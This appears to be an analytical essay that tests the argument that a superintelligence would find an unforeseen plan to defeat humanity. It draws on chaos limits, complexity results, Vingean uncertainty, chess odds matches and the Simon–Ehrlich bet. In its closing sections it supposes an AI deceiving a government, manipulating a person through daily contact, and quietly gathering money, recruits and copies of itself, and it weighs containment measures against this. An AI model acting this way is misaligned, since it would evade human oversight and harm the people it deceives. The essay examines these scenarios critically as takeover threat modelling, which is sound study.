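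On Yudkowsky's scale, the rules of tic-tac-toe are the least rich, followed by those of chess and then Go. A game of tic-tac-toe between two people in a room is richer than all three, because the players can do things the rules don't describe. In a real game of chess, for example, a player who wants to win could choose moves that are likely to fool this particular opponent, or she could annoy, bribe or drug him. She could move the pieces when he looks away, pay the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. His list extends to an AI that makes a badly designed circuit act as a radio and uses it to get onto a wireless network. His precedent is a program that was evolving a clock circuit out of transistors and arrived at a radio instead.

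He concludes that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world interact with many others. He thinks we should give at least a roughly one-in-three chance that a superintelligence has strategies we could not foresee, unless it can do little more than report which mathematical statements are provable.

That figure is modest, and it concerns whether we have missed any options, not whether any of them would win. Yudkowsky's purpose is also partly practical, since he wants engineers to notice whenever their safety case relies on having thought of everything. That advice is sensible even if most unforeseen options turn out to be useless, but it shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how likely a winning plan is.

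The second part of the definition is about what we can prove, so a domain can be rich simply because we are ignorant. Being unable to prove that a goal is impossible doesn't show that it is possible. For example, one ancient problem was to find a way to divide every angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that people "knew" for a long time that this was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what a proof would look like. Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837. Every ruler-and-compass construction can produce only lengths that come from ordinary arithmetic and square roots, and dividing some angles requires other lengths. Before his proof, someone could have wrongly argued that, with infinitely many constructions to try and no proof against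 them, one of them must work.

A large number of options is therefore evidence for a winning plan only if the options differ in ways that matter to the goal. Yudkowsky's chess examples differ in this way, since a player protected against bribed referees may still be drugged, so his list is better evidence than a count of possible actions would be. However, that player also has more options in a rich domain, such as bringing their own food, hiring guards and recording the game from several angles. The definition of a rich domain doesn't determine which side gains more from the extra options.

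### Where prediction runs out

Some researchers have looked for real-world limits that would apply to any intelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider an agent with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They say such an agent might do hardly better than humans at tasks that are either so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody could do them well. They look for the hard kind in chaotic systems, where a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Their standard example is the weather, for which forecasts are fairly good for a few days but after about ten are worse than a guess from historical averages.

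Heninger (2023) works out one case exactly in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player launches a ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If b is uncertain by a small amount db, then θ is uncertain by dθ = db / (R cos θ). The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is uncertain by twice dθ. It then travels at least the distance L to the next disk, and by then its position is uncertain by at least

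2L × dθ = 2L × db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L / R) × db = 5 × db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If the player could aim to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty would be

5^12 × 10^−10 m = 244,140,625 × 10^−10 m ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

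More skill helps only a little. If a player can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty in the ball's position exceeds the radius of a disk by the fourth bounce. Aiming with atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds only eight more bounces.

Perfect launches do exist in this idealised game. A ball that travelled exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce between them for ever. But no agent can launch a ball exactly along a line, so the existence premise has to be about things the agent could actually do, such as aiming at a point to within some margin of error. A freak chain of accidents that would ruin the AI's opponents doesn't count as a plan if starting it requires more precision than physics allows.

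Heninger then argues that if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers in the forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* mostly accept the calculation but reject this argument, because an agent can often control a system that it cannot predict far ahead. One commenter gives the example of tokamaks, which hold hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast controllers did not keep correcting it. Similarly, a player who could nudge the pinball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. An error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction.

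An agent can also avoid the chaos. Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it straight back. An agent that cares only about the score doesn't have to play properly. The same commenter suggests paying a professional to play, moving a magnetic ball from outside the machine, opening the back to change the settings, or faking a photograph of the score. The theorem about bounces doesn't rule out any of these, because it concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch.

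These replies seem right, but to control a system the agent must keep its access to it, notice errors quickly and be able to correct them. Opponents may also push the system the other way, or act at random so that the agent cannot predict what they will do. The pinball argument still rules out plans in which an agent starts a long chain of sensitive events and then has no further influence on it. For example, Heninger and Johnson suggest that if parts of human behaviour are unpredictable, even a superintelligence might find it hard to keep precise, long-term control of a person. That would count against a plan that depends on one perfectly chosen message, but much less against one in which the AI talks to someone every day and adjusts what it says.

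Speed can also affect whether a successful plan exists. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that existing hardware could run human-style thought at least 10,000 times faster than a brain does. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second, so even at 10,000 times the brain's speed there is time for a thousand sequential switches per firing. Thinking faster would mostly help in finding plans, because it doesn't usually change which plans would work. But some plans require a correction every few milliseconds, and only an agent that can react that fast could carry them out.

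### Proved limits and assumed ones

The pinball limit follows from geometry and physics. Many other limits that people rely on are only assumptions, and in October 2026 an important one turned out to be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", each with three parts, and the task is to determine whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to check. Under the hypothesis, no method can avoid exponential growth, because every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c greater than zero.

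Computer scientists used this hypothesis, and a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems were hard. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, discussed several such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Much of the support for such beliefs was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Gasarch gives this reason for some related conjectures in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), and adds that it "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

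As Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI then published an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work, and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Such an algorithm existed throughout the decades in which experts searched for one and failed to find it.

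Defenders of unspecified plans can fairly cite this case against anyone who treats the failure of human experts as proof that there is nothing to find. A failed search is weak evidence of absence if the searchers could easily have missed what was there, as with Watkins's mermaid.

The case also shows that a method's existence may matter little to an agent with limited time and equipment, which needs a plan that works on the problem it faces. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until a problem has 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use. He also notes that many of the limits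 people derived from the hypothesis could be true even if it is false. Someone who had bet that no AI would solve a particular large 3-SAT problem within a month would have had no reason to worry about the refutation.

Assumed limits sometimes turn out to be real. Within a month of the refutation, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture that certain algebraic calculations are much harder than others.

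Gasarch describes a case in which researchers proved both that a method exists and that no better one does. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 multiplications. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that the number of steps need not grow much faster than n^2.25. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would have led him to suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. He writes that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. In November OpenAI did, by showing that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. Even a superintelligence therefore could not find an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two tables with 10,000 rows and columns in fewer than 500 million of these operations.

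A proof that something is impossible covers only the actions that its assumptions allow, so an agent that can act outside those assumptions may still reach the goal. The proof about arithmetic circuits covers only methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions as units. It doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual binary digits, so a faster method of that kind might still exist. Likewise, the theorem about angles assumes an unmarked ruler, and the ancient Greeks already knew how to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler that had two marks on it.

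Defenders can therefore ask whether any proposed proof of containment covers everything the AI could do, including the equivalent of opening the back of the pinball machine. Critics can ask defenders to show that the actions outside the proof would help the AI escape. For example, a marked ruler makes it possible to trisect the angle, but nobody has yet found a Boolean circuit that beats the limit on multiplication.

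## How a result can be predicted when the steps cannot

Even if a plan that would defeat humanity exists, the AI still has to find it. People who can't name the plan can't describe how the AI would find it either. The discovery premise therefore depends on an outcome-only prediction, which is a prediction of how a process will end without the steps that lead there. People make such predictions every day, and some are very reliable.

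### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky gave the standard account in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to see the difference in their moves. He can only guess that each player will make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so he makes the same prediction for both.

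He can still predict that the game will end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to those positions. There are vastly many of them, and he can't describe any in detail, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would contradict his prediction. Unlike the bare claim that a superintelligence would find a way, this prediction is falsifiable, because it specifies the opponent and the rules bring the game to an end.

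Yudkowsky's other example is a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city. A local friend is driving, and Yudkowsky can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction. He is still confident enough that they will reach the airport to rely on the friend when he has a flight to catch. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns.

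He finds this remarkable because people who can predict the end of a process can usually predict the middle by the same method. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, anyone can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives the answer for 37 minutes. But from what he knows about his friend, he can predict only the end of the drive.

One reader who commented on LessWrong's copy of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the thermostat responds to these changes, so they hardly affect the temperature. The driver and the chess champion likewise adjust their actions to produce a result. The comparison makes it less mysterious that we can predict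 a result without knowing the steps, but it also suggests a limit. If the night is too cold for the boiler, the heating will run constantly and the room will still be at 15°C instead of the predicted 20°C.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes our state of mind when we think about an agent more capable than ourselves. We become less sure what it will do and more sure what its actions will achieve. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a being with superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

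If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot always predict them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is by definition more intelligent than any person.

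The proof concerns only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict moves better than chance. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict some of Deep Blue's moves, such as an obvious recapture. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, a person may know the best move every time.

To explain the confidence about results, Arbital describes an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. If you have no idea what Deep Blue will play, you can give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5 percent. Over many games these figures will be accurate in the sense that one in 20 of the moves you label "5 percent" will occur. At every turn, you would make the same prediction for both opponents, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and, if you play reasonably well, to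 beat RandomBlue.

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already described such an opponent, which used his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. He could tell, for example, that Kasparov was more likely to open with his king's pawn than to push his king's knight's pawn two squares, and that Kasparov wouldn't allow an immediate checkmate. But a machine that drew its moves from these guesses would play much worse than Yudkowsky, because he always plays the best move he can see and the machine would play it only some of the time.

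If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes such a move, it has probably found something you missed, and you expect to do worse. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that you have learned something new from Deep Blue's move about what the rules of chess imply. The rules determine the consequences of every move, but no person or program can work them all out. You can therefore have accurate probabilities for the moves without knowing how good they are.

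Unskilled players can also make unpredictable moves. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that if your opponent moves completely at random, you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will win, and each surprise makes you more confident. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI less competent than a human overall may still produce unexpected strategies, because it searches among options that humans find hard to handle. Most stories about AI programs doing something surprising can be read this way, so they are weak evidence for the discovery premise unless the surprising strategy also worked better than what people could do.

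### Ten moves with hidden values

Some arithmetic shows where the difference in results comes from. Suppose a player has ten possible moves, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer who cannot see the values gives each move a 10 percent chance of being played.

A player who chooses at random gets 0.5 on average. A perfect judge sees all ten values and takes the highest. The highest value is below some number x only if all ten values are, which has a probability of x^10. The average of the highest value is therefore

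∫₀¹ (1 − x^10) dx = 1 − 1/11 = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The observer's 10 percent is right for both players, because the best move is equally likely to be any of the ten. But the observer learns about the moves' values only when the perfect judge chooses. If the random player chooses the seventh move, the observer should still expect it to be worth 0.5. If the judge chooses it, the observer should raise that estimate to 0.91 and lower the estimate for each of the other nine to 5/11, or about 0.45, because the judge rejected them.

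The advantage grows over a whole game. Suppose a game lasts 20 turns, each player gets ten new moves every turn, and a player's score is the sum of the values of the moves they choose. The random player averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The judge averages about 18.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and practically never loses.

Now suppose the judge's opponent overlooks one randomly chosen move each turn and takes the best of the other nine. This opponent averages 0.9 per turn, and the judge outscores it in only about 63 percent of games. Knowing which player is better is enough for a confident prediction only if the advantage is large compared with the luck in the game.

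Skill also can't make up for a lack of good moves. If no move is worth more than 0.3, the random player averages 0.15 and the perfect judge averages 0.3 × 10/11, or about 0.27. Even with a million moves to choose from, the judge can't get more than 0.3, so it will always fail if reaching the goal takes a move worth 0.5.

Even when values go up to 1, a perfect judge may fail at a demanding goal. Suppose the goal requires a move worth 0.95 or more. The chance that at least one of the ten moves is good enough is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Someone who chooses at random has a 5 percent chance of success, so perfect judgement makes success about eight times as likely. The judge still fails in about six cases out of ten, because none of the moves is good enough.

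### What the prediction needs

To predict that he will reach the airport, Yudkowsky says, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city. There must also be an open road, which he can take for granted. In general, an outcome-only prediction about an agent needs:

- **Knowledge of the goal.** If the friend secretly wants you to miss the flight, good driving makes it less likely that you will catch it.
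- **Evidence of competence in this domain.** An excellent driver who moved to the city yesterday and has no map may get lost.
- **A success within reach.** If a flood has closed every road to the airport, no driver can get you there.

The unspecified-plan argument takes the goal as given, but predicting what a real AI will do requires evidence about its goals. Arbital suggests that if we can describe the results of an agent's past actions compactly, we might infer that it was aiming at them and expect similar results in future.

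People can sometimes recognise competence without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. We could then conclude that the builders were good engineers, even if we didn't know what they were going to do.

The evidence of AI competence has improved greatly in some domains. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and other major results. This is strong evidence that AI can find proofs that people could not, but weaker evidence about how AI would fare in a conflict with humanity. A mathematical problem doesn't change in response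 to attempts to solve it, and a program can check a finished proof, whereas an AI that is trying to deceive a government may not find out that it has failed until too late.

An agent's average score may not show where it will succeed, even within one domain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares imaginary systems that all succeed 62.5 percent of the time, in conditions that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's success can be predicted fairly well just from how winding the conditions are, and another's just from how foggy they are. For two others, any pattern is much more complicated, if there is one at all. If an average leaves out this much when the conditions are familiar, high average scores on mathematics and programming tests are a poor guide to how an AI would do at something as different as taking power.

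People know least about whether success is possible. Yampolskiy quotes two kinds of argument for limits on what even a very capable agent could do. One relies on well-understood laws. For example, no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The other relies on the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. This would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that such travel is impossible. These limits are real or at least plausible, but they are too remote to show whether an AI could defeat humanity.

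Success may also be easier than it looks to us. Arbital gives the example of cooling a house in the 11th century. People then would have understood a plan to run cold river water over the house's surfaces, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. Similarly, the best plan we can think of may not be the best one there is. But the example doesn't show how much better the best plan is, or whether it is good enough to succeed.

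In chess, a long record of wins is evidence of both competence (the player can find winning moves) and reach (there are winning moves to find). No AI has such a record in a conflict with humanity, so defenders of the argument have to support competence and reach separately.

### Coin tosses and melting ice

One objection is that we can also predict outcomes without predicting the steps when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95 percent of the time. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about pinball. You may be unable to predict the ball's path from bumper to bumper, but you know that gravity, which has no intelligence, will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

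Another commenter replies that in these cases the probabilities of the steps are enough to predict the result. If you know how likely the ball is to go left or right at each point, you can calculate where it will end up. The RandomBlue example shows that the probabilities you give to a chess player's moves are not enough. You also need to know that the player is choosing moves to win.

You can also tell the two kinds of process apart by interfering with them. If someone turns over 50 of the coins that landed heads, the later tosses won't make up for it, whereas a driver will take another road if someone closes the first one.

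This reply is right about the difference, but predictions about agents are, if anything, less reliable than predictions about coins. The range for the number of heads follows from a theorem about fair and independent tosses, while confidence in a driver depends on what we know about the driver and the roads.

The ice cube that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain "easy calls" is more like the coins than like Kasparov. It melts because of the average behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules, not because anything is trying to melt it. Yampolskiy mentions a similar result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some physical processes is predictable even though no shortcut exists for working out their exact course. These examples show that someone can know the end of a process without knowing the steps, but they aren't evidence that an AI would win, because that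 prediction depends on the AI's skill and on what is within its reach.

### Can anyone foretell new knowledge?

The physicist David Deutsch has a more fundamental objection, which he takes from Popper. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the original argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. We can't predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because that would mean knowing today what we will only discover tomorrow. Therefore we can't predict the course of history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee later improvements in farming.

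In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. Even if the forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have wrongly concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, because they couldn't foresee the environmental movement that would turn people against nuclear power.

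Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which doesn't. In a passage from one of his books, quoted by Zender, Deutsch writes that no good explanation "can predict the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. He accepts a calculated probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a summary of one of his talks, gives as his reason that we don't know what the possible outcomes are or what options people will have.

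A follower of Deutsch applies this to AI in *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and argues that forecasts of AI's progress are prophecy, even when they look statistical. The objection also applies to the discovery premise. If an AI would win by discovering something new, then on Deutsch's view nobody can assign a probability to its victory, so critics can't use his argument to show that the victory is unlikely.

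The usual reply is that we can know something about the future without knowing everything about it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes this point against Popper, and mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a television set. Popper's contradiction arises only if someone predicts the content of a discovery. A spectator can predict that Kasparov will find a strong move without knowing the move.

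McDonough notes that Popper accepted conditional social predictions, such as economists' forecasts of the effect of a particular tax cut. The unspecified-plan argument is also conditional, but its conditions are much vaguer. Economists can describe the economy and the tax cut, and have seen earlier tax cuts, while nobody can yet describe the superintelligence or the world it would act in.

Deutsch's supporters sometimes answer the chess example by saying that chess programs don't create knowledge, and that human players create only small amounts in a familiar field. On this view, predicting that Kasparov will win is like predicting that a novelist will finish a book, and we can't infer from it what would happen if an agent made discoveries of a new kind. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that language models only "remix" what is in their training data.

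That last claim no longer fits the evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any training data, because nobody had one. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. This matters to Deutsch, who thinks that people are distinguished by choosing their own motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it picked that problem. An AI that works on problems people give it doesn't meet this standard, but the unspecified-plan argument doesn't depend on who chose the goal.

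Deutsch himself expects some discoveries that nobody has yet made. He told Walker that he knows of no law of physics that limits the human lifespan, and that the processes that kill people are physical faults we could undo with the right knowledge. He therefore expects people to overcome ageing, although he can't name the cure. He calls this a conjecture and says that giving a date would be prophecy. Defenders of the unspecified-plan argument could also call their claim a conjecture, but they could then no longer call it an easy prediction.

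The objection is most persuasive when it reminds us that humans will learn too. Deutsch says that although a few people could work on ways to destroy civilisation, many more could work on countermeasures. McDonough makes a related point, that Karl Marx's predictions of revolution gave capitalists a chance to read about the faults of capitalism and correct them. Warnings about AI might also help people prevent the predicted harm.

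How much countermeasures help depends partly on what the defenders know. Suppose that in the ten-move example they can block three moves before the perfect judge chooses. If they know which three are best, the judge is left with the fourth best, worth 7/11 (about 0.64) on average. If they have to guess, the judge still gets the best of the remaining seven, worth 7/8 (about 0.88) on average. Blocking moves therefore achieves little against an agent whose best options the defenders can't recognise. They would do better to make every move less effective, for example by limiting the money and computers that the AI controls. If this halved the value of all ten moves, the judge would get only about 0.45 on average, and the defenders wouldn't need to know which move it would choose.

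## How such predictions have fared in chess, commodity prices and mathematics

Anyone can test a claim that somebody will find a way if it specifies a goal, a deadline and the obstacles. Chess players have done this for decades with ratings and handicaps. The economist Julian Simon did it in 1980 with a bet on metal prices, and OpenAI came close in 2026 when it gave one model thousands of unsolved math problems.

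### An 800-point lead

Chess ratings turn a prediction like the one about Kasparov and Mr. G into a number. Under the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 10/11, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to

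E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

The formula doesn't use any information about openings or moves, and every game tests it. After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, often 10 for strong players. With K = 10, a favourite with an expected score of 0.99 gains 0.1 points for winning and loses 9.9 for losing, so an undeserved rating soon falls.

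The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish's expected score against the record holder is 0.991 per game. Over a hundred games the human would score about one point, which the essay says would almost certainly come from two draws. The expected score is approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

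The same essay describes a position that humans judge better than Stockfish does. White has extra pieces but cannot break through, so the game is an obvious draw, yet Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. An engine can therefore beat any human without being better at every part of chess. The essay concludes that an AI could win a fight for control of the future despite similar gaps in its abilities.

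That seems right about skill. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a newly built AI would start with far less money, weaponry and electricity than humanity has.

### What skill can make up for

Stronger chess players have long "given odds" to weaker ones by starting without some of their pieces. If a handicap brings the score to 50 percent, the missing pieces are worth the difference between the players' ratings.

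An amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549, with Stockfish missing various pieces. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gave the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur needed about 30 more to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

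The amateur avoided gross mistakes and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and each side starts with 39. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30, so the human has 30 percent more. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50 percent more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The amateur concluded that some shortages are too great for any intelligence to overcome, so it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

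However, Stockfish searches for moves that hold up against the best replies, which is a poor approach for a side that can win only if its opponent makes a mistake. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions for playing at odds. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games "playing the best moves is much less important than creating and maintaining tension", and that the engine must often accept an even worse position to get a chance of winning.

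These versions do far better. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, reports their results against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura is one of the world's best players at fast chess. The other results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In blitz each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in bullet even less.

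| Leela plays without | Opponent | Human's time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |
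| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong's result won him a $300 prize offered to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games at that time limit, and nobody else reached an even score.

In blitz, a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela when it plays without a queen. The amateur who easily beat Stockfish at the same handicap was rated more than a thousand points below that. The time limits may account for part of this, but the amateur's results seem to reflect Stockfish's unsuitability for playing without a queen as well as the limits of skill. Anyone estimating what a clever opponent can do with few resources should therefore ask whether that opponent is trying to exploit human mistakes.

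Time matters about as much as material. Turned round, the Elo formula gives the rating at which a player would be expected to get a given share p of the points:

rating = opponents' average rating + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Leela without a rook scored 44.5 out of 59 in blitz against grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In the slow games in Jerusalem, it scored 22 out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to 2321. Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. Giving the humans more time lowered its rating by nearly 600 points, enough to reduce a player's expected score from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

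Individual players show the same effect when Leela plays without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six and drew four of his ten blitz games, but won one and drew three of four other games. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes an update from Kaufman with one game left in Benjamin's slow eight-game match. Benjamin led 4–3, so he could no longer lose it.

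An extra piece is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. Kaufman has estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to someone near international master level, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because a child that age will soon lose a piece by accident. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, measured against Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Humanity's lead in factories and armies over a newly built AI would likewise help only to the extent that people could use it in time and without serious mistakes.

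Nobody can calculate from these games how large a lead humanity would need. Players found the break-even handicaps by trying them, and nobody knows whether the disadvantage of an AI that controls one data centre is comparable to missing a knight or to missing every piece but the king. An AI could also earn money, recruit people and copy itself before anyone knew that a conflict had begun, whereas a chess engine cannot add pieces unnoticed. Humans would have advantages too, since a government can take months over a decision, consult thousands of experts, use other AI systems and cut off the electricity. Leela's odds versions had also played over a million games by December 2025, while an AI could rehearse only parts of a conflict, such as breaking into computers.

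### Five metals and ten years

Simon believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages of raw materials. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less or find a substitute. He couldn't say which of these would happen for a given material, or how, so he was arguing from an unspecified plan, with humanity as the capable agent.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, thought that a growing population would run short of resources. Simon offered to bet that any raw material his opponents chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at 29 September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the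 difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. Simon risked more, because prices can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. The metals had lost more than half of their value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

By then people could name the methods. In *Betting on the Planet* (1990), the journalist John Tierney listed new nickel mines, better ways of refining ores, aluminium cans instead of tin ones, ceramic cutting tools instead of tungsten ones, and satellites and optical fibres instead of copper wires for telephone calls. Simon didn't need to foresee any of these to win. But prices also fell for reasons that had little to do with ingenuity, including a recession in the early 1980s and the collapse of a cartel that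 had kept tin expensive.

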